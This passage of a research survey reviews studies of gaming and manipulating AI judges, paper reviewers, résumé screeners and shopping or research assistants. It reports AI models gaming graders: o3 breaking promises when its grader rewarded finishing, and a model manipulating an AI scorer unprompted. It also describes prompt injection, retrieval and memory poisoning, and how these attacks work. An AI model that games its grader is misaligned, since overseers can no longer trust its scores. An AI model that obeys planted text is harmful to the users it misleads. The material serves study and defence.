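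The other two tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. Four tasks are a small sample, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Still, an operator can easily have a judge solve a few problems with known answers before trusting it with similar ones. A smaller, cheaper judge solved the merging task all three times and was fooled by only four of 96 programs, so a bigger model is not always the safer choice.

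Gozel examined 24 relevant default settings in eight popular evaluation tools, and none made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view, the version that failed in Zhou's test.

### Manipulation without instructions

Nobody told Zhou's model or Gozel's to deceive a judge. The wrong answers spread because training and selection kept whatever the judge accepted, which can happen even if a model has no information about the judge. A model with that information might also deliberately seek the judge's approval. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model, unprompted, tried to manipulate an AI system that was scoring its work, but never did so when told that humans would score it.

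*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes models more inclined to side with their grader. This is hard to observe because a model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as grader and developers agree. Stating in the prompt that they disagree doesn't solve the problem, since the model may recognise a test and choose the answer it predicts the testers want.

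The researchers instead changed what the model believed by further training two copies of it on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
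|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning, in which a grader supplied the rewards. The researchers found a similar average trend across 14 tests of harmless preferences about coding style, although its strength varied between tests. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and did not mention a grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents.

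In a further experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. Learning to cheat in one setting may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in others.

All the o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, so the results don't show how often released models behave this way. The results also measure willingness to follow the grader, not skill at deceiving it. But developers often use automated graders in training, and an agent that has learned to look for what a grader rewards could do the same with a shop's ranker or an employer's résumé screener.

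### Résumés

An applicant can benefit from a judge's bias without trying to. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI became common and had several language models write a new opening summary for each. They then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one.

The researchers measured bias as the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one, after allowing for differences in quality. Across the main models, this bias ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. The top figure corresponds to a model choosing its own summary 91% of the time. The results were less consistent when a model compared its summary with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not.

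In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If a human-written résumé had a 20% chance, one from the employer's model would have about a 25% to 32% chance. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. An AI agent that applies for jobs could exploit this by finding out which model an employer uses and writing résumés with it.

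Two simple measures reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. One was telling the judge to ignore where a summary came from, and the other was having it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. Real employers may see smaller effects, because the judges in this experiment read only the summaries. The models are also from 2024 or earlier.

Other applicants try to influence the judge directly. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added one sentence to artificial résumés for an IT support job. The sentence mentioned no new qualification. It either praised the applicant, which is gaming, or ordered the judge to rank the applicant first, which is a prompt injection.

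The judge ranked ten equally qualified applicants at a time. When only one résumé contained praise, it rose by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge and 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. When it contained the order instead, the gains were 4.1 and 2.4 places, respectively. The gains shrank as more applicants used the trick, and with DeepSeek they almost disappeared once about eight of the ten did.

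Competition explains part of this, because one applicant can rise only if others fall. For example, a judge might always rank résumés with the extra sentence above those without it.

| Résumés with the sentence | Their average gain | Average loss for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places |
| 8 | 1 place | 4 places |
| 10 | 0 places | |

DeepSeek's average gain of 4.2 places was close to the maximum of 4.5. In this simple model, the average gain falls to zero as more applicants add the sentence, although the judge remains just as easy to fool. The incentive to cheat doesn't fall either, since an honest applicant who adds the sentence moves up by an average of 4.5 places however many others have already done so. The actual results were somewhat more reassuring, because few résumés rose at all when eight used the sentence. DeepSeek may therefore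 also have given less weight to a claim that most applicants made. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on applicants who stayed honest.

In another test, each group had five applicants with ten years of experience and five with only five years. Praise usually had less effect in these groups, but orders could still work very well. With DeepSeek as the judge, a less experienced applicant who used the order rose by an average of 6.5 places. If the less experienced applicants normally filled the bottom five places, that would mean rising from an average of eighth to between first and second, ahead of most applicants with twice the experience.

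The experiment used one job description, and years of experience were the only difference in quality. It still suggests that a trick's success rate can be a misleading measure of a judge's security, because that rate depends on how many other people are using the trick.

### Fabricated and rewritten papers

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested in *BadScientist* whether AI reviewers could recognise fabricated research. They had GPT-5 write machine learning papers with invented results, using five ways of making weak evidence look strong. Three OpenAI models then reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their scores.

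The researchers set two pass marks using 200 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The stricter mark gave the acceptance rate closest to the conference's own, which was 32%. Papers above the looser mark had an estimated 50% or better chance of being accepted by human reviewers.

| How the paper misled | Accepted at the stricter mark | Accepted at the looser mark | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
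|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally large improvements | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Selective comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Impressive-looking statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

The fabricated papers therefore did at least as well at the stricter threshold as real submissions would be expected to. GPT-5 received no feedback from the reviewers, so an author that could learn from their scores might do better. Combining all five methods raised more suspicion than using any one of them, and was less successful than claiming large improvements alone.

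The AI reviewers often gave passing scores to papers they had flagged. When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still passed the paper in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the method. Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to check for fabrication in a test with 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. The share of papers flagged rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. They did not report separately how many of the additional acceptances were fabricated papers.

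The 28% acceptance rate is a reason for caution about the main results. At their earlier rates for real and fabricated papers, the reviewers would have accepted about 40% of this mixture, so acceptance rates may vary considerably between samples.

The models were not much better than chance at detecting fabricated papers. The best, o3, flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones. The researchers recommend that a senior human reviewer approve any paper with an integrity concern before it passes. With o3 as the detector, this rule would send almost half of all real papers to a senior reviewer.

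Researchers can also raise the scores of genuine papers without improving the research. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, giving it an AI review of each one. No human checked the rewrites. Across four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

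It is hard to tell how much of this was gaming, since a clearer paper deserves some credit. The rewriting mostly changed the style, adding cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Some of the larger changes added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rewriting added no new experiments, so the evidence for each paper's claims can't have become stronger. The study did not ask human reviewers to score the papers before and after rewriting, which would have been the best way to separate better explanation from manipulation.

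The rewritten papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rising by 6.5%. Documents in ranking contests similarly converge on the winner's style.

AI reviewers may favour AI authors as well. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write papers on the same topics as 100 written by humans. The system predicted its experimental results without running the experiments, and the researchers limited how large the predicted improvements could be. All three AI reviewers gave the AI-written papers slightly higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points.

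The researchers then showed human experts the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI-written paper. The experts preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the AI-written one in 10. This sample is too small to establish that experts prefer the human-written papers, but it does not support the AI reviewers' preference.

### Hidden instructions and the response of conferences

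In 2025, reports emerged that some authors had put invisible instructions in their preprints (papers posted online before review) telling AI reviewers to be positive. Hidden instructions can also target AI assistants that choose products, but a conference has more power over its authors than most websites have over theirs. According to Baumann and colleagues, most conferences forbid hidden instructions and reject a paper without review if they find any.

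The rules are much less clear about rewriting. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), for example, bans prompt injection but lets authors use language models to help with writing. An author could therefore gain from an automated rewrite without breaking the ban, but would still be responsible for any false statements the rewrite adds.

Conferences also have to control how reviewers use language models. ICML 2026 let authors choose whether their reviewers could make limited use of them or none. It put watermarks in the papers to detect forbidden use and found violations in about 1% of reviews. It then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers linked to those papers had broken the rule they had agreed to. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models, and detection software classed 21% of its 75,800 reviews as AI-generated.

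### Should AI review papers?

Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not produce reviews. AI reviewers are more likely than human reviewers to share mistakes, so an author who learns to impress one may impress many others. Human reviewers are inconsistent too. An experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 suggested that other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But people's mistakes tend to differ, so they partly cancel out when a conference combines reviewers' opinions.

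In a test on 60 papers, scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also reused phrases more than human reviewers did. One phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

Li and colleagues found a much higher correlation with human scores, between 0.40 and 0.59. They used newer models and a more elaborate process in which simulated authors replied to the reviews. Agreement was also easier because their sample left out borderline papers and consisted half of clearly rejected papers and half of clearly accepted ones. Both studies' results are therefore compatible with AI reviewers that can recognise very good and very bad papers but are unreliable near the pass mark, where a gain of 0.45 points matters most.

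Baumann and colleagues also compared human and AI scores on 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the human scores were more accurate, because the conference used reviews to make its decisions and may have given less weight to those that looked machine-written.

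The evidence that AI is useful for giving advice is better. In a trial covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system suggested ways for human reviewers to improve their reviews, and 27% of those who received suggestions updated their reviews. At the AAAI conference in 2026, which provided AI reviews alongside human ones, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor problems and to contain technical errors.

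AI reviews can help authors improve their papers before submission. Li and colleagues had a model revise papers in response to AI reviews. People then checked 174 of the reviews' criticisms that could be fixed by editing the text, and found that the revisions had addressed 47% of them. Weaker papers gained the most.

The disagreement is mainly about who makes the decision. Authors can ignore a mistaken suggestion but not a mistaken rejection. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI may suit tasks whose results people can quickly check, such as finding references that don't exist. They are more sceptical of tools that look for scientific errors, because false alarm rates can reach 35%.

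NeurIPS 2026 designed an experiment to measure the benefits of AI assistance more directly. It randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with a general AI assistant, or with one that follows a set structure. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to also test whether people can deliberately raise a paper's score without improving the research, before AI influences any decision.

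## AI assistants that choose products and sources since 2024

An AI assistant that recommends products has to find the candidates as well as judge them, unlike an AI reviewer, which judges papers that a conference has already collected. The assistant usually searches the web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to influence its answer. The user sees a short recommendation and a few sources, and seldom learns which pages the assistant left out.

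### How an assistant reaches a recommendation

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that other software has just fetched. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. A retriever compares the question with every document and picks the closest matches. A reranker, often a language model, ranks those matches and drops the weaker ones. A generator, also a language model, reads the rest and writes the answer. In the paper's tests, the retriever passed on ten products, the reranker kept five and the generator recommended three.

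More complex assistants write their own search queries first, and some keep notes about the user between conversations. Text from outside the assistant can affect every step.

| Step | How a seller's text can affect it |
|---|---|
| Writing search queries | An unfamiliar term in a listing can lead the assistant to look it up |
| Retrieving pages | Wording that resembles likely questions makes a page easier to find |
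| Reranking | Favourable claims, or orders addressed to the model, can move a page up |
| Writing the answer | The same text can promote a product or discredit its rivals |
| Storing memories | A planted "preference" can influence later conversations |

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) examines the first of these steps. Its researchers add a made-up concept, such as "blizyester", to a product listing and record whether the agent searches for it. If agents search for such terms, a seller could invent a feature and publish the page that explains it.

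### From clearer writing to hidden orders

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or altering web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. The term covers both honest and dishonest methods, as the seller of the kettle might use them:

| Method | What the seller does | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer writing | Lists the kettle's capacity and boiling time | Better information |
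| Matching the question | Repeats phrases that buyers use, such as "best cheap kettle" | Nothing new |
| Planted falsehood | Invents a safety award, or poses as a customer on a forum | False information |
| Prompt injection | Hides an order to recommend only this kettle | An answer that follows the seller's instructions |

Even honest methods can affect whether a source appears in an AI answer. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, cite earlier work showing this effect for authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics. A true and relevant statistic can help the reader, but the assistant may favor a page because it includes a statistic, without checking the statistic itself.

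### The experiments of 2024

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) used one language model to search for text that would raise a product in another model's ranking. They collected manufacturers' web pages for eight brands of each of 50 kinds of product, and tried to promote the product that the recommending model normally ranked lowest.

The attacking model wrote several pieces of text to add to the product's page. The researchers tested each piece on the recommending model, kept the most successful ones and gave the results to the attacking model, which wrote improved versions. A product scored 8 if the recommending model mentioned it first, 7 if second, and so on.

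| Recommending model | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

GPT-4 Turbo was more vulnerable than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although its normal rankings depended mostly on product names and very little on the content of the pages. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may make it respond to instructions wherever they appear, including in a web page.

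Sonar belongs to Perplexity, an AI search company. The researchers reused the text that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo and did not tune it for Sonar. The test showed that an attack could transfer to a commercial model. Because the researchers gave Sonar links to the altered pages, the test did not show that Sonar would have found them itself.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested attacks on live products, which they reported to the affected companies in March 2024. They published pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to compare these cameras with real ones. Planted instructions raised the recommendation rate of the invented cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for cameras from established brands.

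They also tested plugins, which are outside services that a model can choose to call. One news plugin became up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its rivals when its description made extreme accusations against them. A description that only praised the plugin had not been enough.

An attacker can also place the text on a page that seems unconnected to the product. This worked in at most 25% of attempts on Bing, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successful cases, however, the answer did not mention that page. A company that benefited could plausibly deny involvement.

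### Why sellers attack when all of them lose

When Bing compared two similar fictional cameras, A and B, it always recommended both. Once A's page contained an attack on Bing, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend A as B. If it still recommended A in every answer, it recommended B in 40% of them.

Suppose each buyer picks at random from the cameras in the answer. Without an attack, each seller gets half the sales. When only A attacks, it gets every sale in the 60% of answers that leave B out and half the sales in the other 40%, or 80% in total. If both attack and a share p of answers still recommend something, each seller gets p/2, because both are in the same position. The table gives A's sales followed by B's.

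| | B stays honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | 50%, 50% | 20%, 80% |
| A attacks | 80%, 20% | p/2, p/2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma if p is between 40% and 100%. Each seller then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet if both attack, both end up with less than the 50% they had when they were honest. Nestaas and colleagues observed this pattern with four competing products. Sellers generally had an incentive to attack, but the products lost recommendations overall as more pages contained attacks.

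The pattern varied between models. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks. If refusals push p below 40%, a seller facing one attacker does better by staying honest, because p/2 is then below 20%. However, the first attacker still gains, and buyers often get no answer.

Real sellers compete repeatedly, so they might hold back from attacks for fear of retaliation. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to attack. One likely reason is that attacks are cheap. If an attempt costs $10 and earns $1,000 when it works, cutting its success rate from 80% to 5% still brings in $50 per attempt on average. The paper suggests raising the cost of attacks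 and rewarding sellers for a long record of honest behaviour.

### Whether the text reaches the model

The 2024 experiments mostly gave the altered page directly to the model. In a complete system, a retriever must first find the page, and the added text might change whether it does. Yin and colleagues therefore tested seven published attacks on an Amazon product collection, rebuilding the search index after each change.

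When the target was the tenth-ranked product, the retriever dropped it in about a fifth of cases. It most often dropped pages containing fixed orders to the model, of which only 59% were still retrieved. The orders had little to do with what shoppers were searching for, so they made the page a weaker match. Pages with text that a language model had written and refined were usually still retrieved, because the text still resembled a product description.

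The reranker, by contrast, raised the average success of the attacks by 16.5 percentage points in tests without the retrieval step, because it moved altered products up the list before the generator received them. The reranker and the generator were the same small model, Qwen3-8B, so text that manipulated one was likely to manipulate the other. A system that uses different models might be harder to attack.

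Across the whole pipeline, attacks that rely on strings of optimized characters succeeded less than 2% of the time, even though the attacker had full access to the model. Only attacks written by language models remained effective. A detector the researchers trained on a small set of attacks recognised nearly all of them, with an F1 score of 97.3%, but the researchers did not let attackers adapt to it. Existing detectors worked inconsistently across attacks.

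### Forum pages that research agents keep finding

A seller can add text to a page that already appears in search results instead of getting a new page into them. Zhang and colleagues call this attack WARP, short for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. They aimed it at deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and combine the results into a long report with sources.

So many searches might seem to protect the agent from any single bad page. But on subjects such as cancelling a subscription, people mostly share advice in online discussions, and a popular thread can match many versions of the same question. The researchers measured this with a page's recurrence:

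recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions on the topic

Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. Each agent retrieved at least one of these pages for two or more questions in at least ten of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

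The researchers did not post anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or company to the short extract from one frequently retrieved page. If a search did not return that page, nothing changed. They then recorded three outcomes separately:

- **Exposure:** the agent received the altered text.
- **Citation:** the agent cited the altered page.
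- **Mention:** the final report named the invented product or company.

A report can cite the page without repeating the false claim, so counting citations alone would overstate the attack's success. Only exposed runs produced reports that mentioned the invented name, so the overall mention rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs. For Co-STORM, this is 60.6% × 50.6%, or 30.7%.

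| Result of altering one page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention when exposed | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The invented names appeared in 38–51% of reports when the agent retrieved the altered page, and in 22–37% of all reports. Altering three pages instead of one raised the share of all reports to 33–46%, mainly because the agents were more likely to retrieve at least one of them.

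Agents may read a whole discussion instead of a short extract, so in another test the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads on three pages. The added text made up at most 4% of what the agents read, but 30% to 53% of the reports exposed to it mentioned the invented name.

Results also depended on the topic. Among exposed reports, 45% to 100% recommended an invented roadside assistance company, but 0% to 30% mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced no exposure, because the agents found few discussion pages that came up repeatedly.

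Some test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers chose the target page by watching which pages each agent retrieved for the same questions, whereas a real attacker would have to infer the likely pages from ordinary searches. The program that wrote the planted text had also seen 80% of the questions. Moderators had no chance to delete the text, and all three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards. But in the full threads, the planted text came at the very end, where it was least likely to be read, and a real attacker could use fake votes to move a comment up.

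After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that similar attacks were already happening there and changed their moderation. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums. It retrieved altered text for 21.5% of them, and 10% of its reports mentioned a nonexistent supplement. This rate was lower than in the main test, but the questions were more varied and the advice could affect someone's health.

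Excluding pages written by the public stopped the attack and lowered an automated rating of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although Zhang and colleagues warn that the rating may not capture the value of first-hand experience. Filters that look for strange, unpredictable wording helped little because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts. Yin and colleagues had a different result with a detector trained to recognise prompt injections, but a false recommendation from an apparent customer contains no instruction for such a detector to find.

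### What researchers tested on commercial systems

Zhang and colleagues studied commercial research agents only by recording which sources OpenAI's and Google's agents cited. They did not attack any commercial agent because they could not intercept the companies' searches and considered it unethical to plant false text on the live web.

| Commercial system | What researchers did | How the system got the page |
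|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot and Perplexity | Attacked them with live pages | Most prompts named the researchers' site |
| Perplexity's Sonar model | Attacked it with live pages | The prompt included links |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Recorded its citations | No attack |
| Gemini Deep Research | Recorded its citations | No attack |

Gemini's agent took 12.1% of its citations from sites where the public can contribute, and 102 of those pages were cited more than once within a topic. Only three of the 748 citations from OpenAI's agent were to such sites. Gemini's agent may therefore be more exposed to WARP. However, an agent can use a page without citing it, and neither figure measures whether a planted claim would reach the final report.

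Nestaas and colleagues came closest to testing a complete attack on a commercial system. They put a hidden instruction on their own laboratory's GitHub page, then asked Bing and three models on Perplexity about the laboratory without telling them to look at GitHub. In all 28 answers they counted, the assistant called the GitHub page the best or most reliable source. They excluded Perplexity runs in which the assistant had not read the page, so the result doesn't give the attack's overall success rate. Microsoft has since added protections to Bing.

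### Planted memories

Some companies now try to influence what an assistant stores in memory about its user. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding at least 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies, in links its researchers saw in email over 60 days. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products.

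The prompts were usually behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved this, it could treat the company's claim as the user's own preference in later conversations. Someone who clicked the button on an article about budgeting might get investment advice months later that favoured the article's publisher.

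This is poisoning as well as prompt injection. It resembles the attack on recommenders with written memories, but here the user unknowingly delivers the false information. Microsoft also warns that if an assistant learns to trust a whole site, it may extend that trust to comments strangers have posted there.

All the prompts came from real businesses, and free software lets website owners add such buttons with little technical skill. Microsoft's count is evidence that companies are attempting this, but it doesn't show whether they succeed. The effects varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own Copilot. Users can usually inspect and delete saved memories, but they first have to suspect something is wrong.

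### One-sided evidence and stronger models

An assistant can also make a skewed decision from documents that contain no instructions or planted facts, if the selection of documents favoured one side. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested this effect with 3,500 runs and 12,000 decisions. The study of the social media feed attack described earlier did not measure it.

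The agents read short, artificial posts about remote work and then chose a company policy. Full-time office work scored 0, a hybrid policy scored 1 and remote-first work scored 2. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, chose remote-first work in all 50 runs after reading balanced or mostly pro-remote posts. After reading mostly pro-office posts, it chose a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 runs, which lowered the average score by 0.68. Changing only the order of the posts made no significant difference. Gemma 4 chose the hybrid policy every time.

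An earlier version of the study suggested that feeds could shift a model's choice more easily in one direction than the other, depending on the model's default. Usman dropped this conclusion after measuring what the models chose without any posts. The first experiment also did not separate the effect of the posts' position from the effects of their relevance and style.

The new version includes a short test for operators. They show a model five documents favouring one side, then five favouring the other, and compare its decisions. In three models that Usman had set aside to check the method, the effect of five documents correlated at 0.855 with the effect of 45 different ones. Of 18 combinations of model and decision, 13 shifted by at least 0.2 points with the longer set. The short test identified nine of these and missed four, with no false alarms.

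When the models were told that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have favoured one side, the effect fell by only 0.025 points on average, which could have been due to chance.

Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more resistant. Usman ran them in Codex, the company's agent software, and found that 45 one-sided documents caused no statistically significant shift on any of six decisions. The largest average shift was 0.40 points, and with 20 runs in each condition, the test could have missed real effects. Five documents moved one version, Sol, by 0.70 points on a question about judging employees' performance. The resistance may also come from the Codex software rather than the models.

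The evidence that stronger models resist manipulation better is therefore mixed. GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, but that attack used planted instructions, which Usman's posts did not contain. Resistance to a one-sided set of opinions is also weak evidence that a model would resist a false customer review. WARP would test this more directly, but Zhang and colleagues ran it with only one language model.

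### Rules against seeding sources

AI developers can also restrict what their customers produce. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8 and in force since November 12, combined its rules on deceptive campaigns, previously spread over several sections, into one. The company had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude, its language model, to run fake accounts and invented news sites, which its rules already prohibited.

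The new section also bans using Claude to manipulate the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). The ban covers fake reviews and networks of websites built for this purpose. *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* (Southern, 2026) describes the prohibited act as seeding these sources with misleading content. Anthropic's earlier rules for agents prohibited related behaviour such as click farming and manipulating traffic figures.

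Rijo reports that Anthropic can now restrict a customer it suspects of breaking the policy. Under the previous wording, it had to learn of a violation first. The change could help because a single request often looks harmless. For example, a request for a positive kettle review might come from someone who owns the kettle or from a company that plans to post the review under 50 names, and the developer may never see where the text ends up.

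The rule applies only to people who use Anthropic's products, and a determined seller could avoid it by running an open model on its own computers. Google's spam policy applies to such sellers' websites whatever tool they used, but it covers only Google's search results.

Both companies also have to decide what counts as manipulation. An instruction hidden in white text is an easy case, but text that echoes the user's request is harder. When Nestaas and colleagues asked for the best camera, text that echoed this request made the attacker's camera the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for other wording. Traditional search engines encourage site owners to use the words that people search for, so a rule against echoing requests would also ban ordinary good practice.

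Truth is a better test than style, but it takes a lot of work to apply and doesn't settle every case. Somebody would have to check whether a kettle really is the best cheap one, and the answer may depend on the buyer. A company could also publish dozens of accurate pages that all leave out the same fault in its product. An assistant that retrieved mostly those pages would be relying on the kind of one-sided evidence that changed decisions in Usman's experiment.

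## Securing a deployed optimizer as more of its users are agents

Websites have long tried to prevent abuse by checking whether visitors are human, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for programs. These checks were useful while most automated visitors were unwelcome, but they never tested whether a visitor was honest. They let in a person paid by a seller to write fake reviews and block an AI agent shopping for an honest customer.

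Card companies now want merchants to ask questions other than whether a visitor is human. Visa says in *From bot to buyer* that agents' payments often match the patterns that older fraud systems block. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, told merchants that they need to know whether an agent is legitimate, whether the customer authorized the purchase and whether the agent followed the customer's instructions.

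Operators have four main alternatives. They can look for manipulation, limit how much any one visitor can move a score, ask for proof of identity, or change the objective so that gaming it brings less benefit.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

Google researchers have described two systems that look for groups of video channels secretly run by one party. The channels publish "AI slop" (mass-produced, low-quality AI media). The videos differ slightly from one another, so software that searches for exact copies misses them.

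*The Synthetic Gap* (Mathur, Zhao and colleagues) presents SAFE, which uses several AI agents to investigate a group of channels. One compares the channels' content, looking for shared scripts and visual faults. Another examines behaviour, such as whether all the channels upload within the same five seconds from identical software. A third maps the connections between accounts. A coordinating agent checks their findings and decides whether the group is a coordinated operation or a set of unrelated users.

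The paper refers to early deployment results but gives no figures, and it lists accuracy and speed as future measurements. The researchers plan to define accuracy as agreement with human analysts, so SAFE could score well while repeating the analysts' mistakes. Search Engine Journal suggested that SAFE might be part of Google's September 2026 search spam update, but the paper never mentions Search, as Rijo points out in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks* (2026). Google's known system for detecting search spam is SpamBrain, which can demote a page, remove it or cancel the value of its links, according to Rijo's *Explaining SpamBrain* (2026).

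There is more evidence on S-CTS, which Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. The system finds accounts that probably belong to one party, then uses a language model to classify their content. It handles clear cases automatically and sends the rest to people. When it automatically classified content as breaking the rules, it was right 92% to 95% of the time. It caught 83% of the synthetic narration that broke the rules, but only 68% of the sexual content. Automatic approval was riskier, since 28% of the content it approved in the category for shocking and gory videos should not have passed.

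Google has published two abstracts for this work, with conflicting accounts of its status. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that a major video platform deployed the system and removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe an evaluation on 16,250 candidate channels a week, with a false alarm rate below 0.05%. Automation saved about 83 hours of human review according to one abstract, and more than 1,100 hours a week according to the other. Outsiders can't tell from these abstracts how well the system works in live use.

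Neither paper tests an attacker that adapts. Real spammers could have responded to S-CTS during its six months, but the S-CTS paper doesn't report whether its detection rate changed. There were also few labelled examples from the newest video generators. A spammer could easily avoid some of the warning signs, for instance by using a script to spread uploads over several hours. Using separate devices and network connections for each channel would cost more, so shared devices and connections should remain useful signals for longer.

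Honest use of agents could weaken these signals too. If thousands of customers use the same company's shopping agent, their visits may come from the same network and identical software, and contain similar wording. A detector that treats those similarities as proof that one party controls the visits would group unrelated people together.

### Detecting manipulated listings

A seller can manipulate a recommender with a single account by rewriting a product's title or description. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) proposes a detector for this manipulation. In training, the detector receives pairs of texts, one honest and one manipulated, and picks the one it considers manipulated. After every three mistakes, a stronger language model compares the errors and revises a written list of warning signs. To judge a new listing, the detector applies the list and looks up the three most similar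 training examples.

The researchers tested it on six kinds of attack, from deliberate typing errors to complete rewrites by a language model.

| | Amazon products | Yelp businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated texts that GuardAgent caught | 88% | 68% |
| Manipulated texts that the best other method caught | 79% | 65% |
| Honest texts that GuardAgent wrongly flagged | 3% | 1% |

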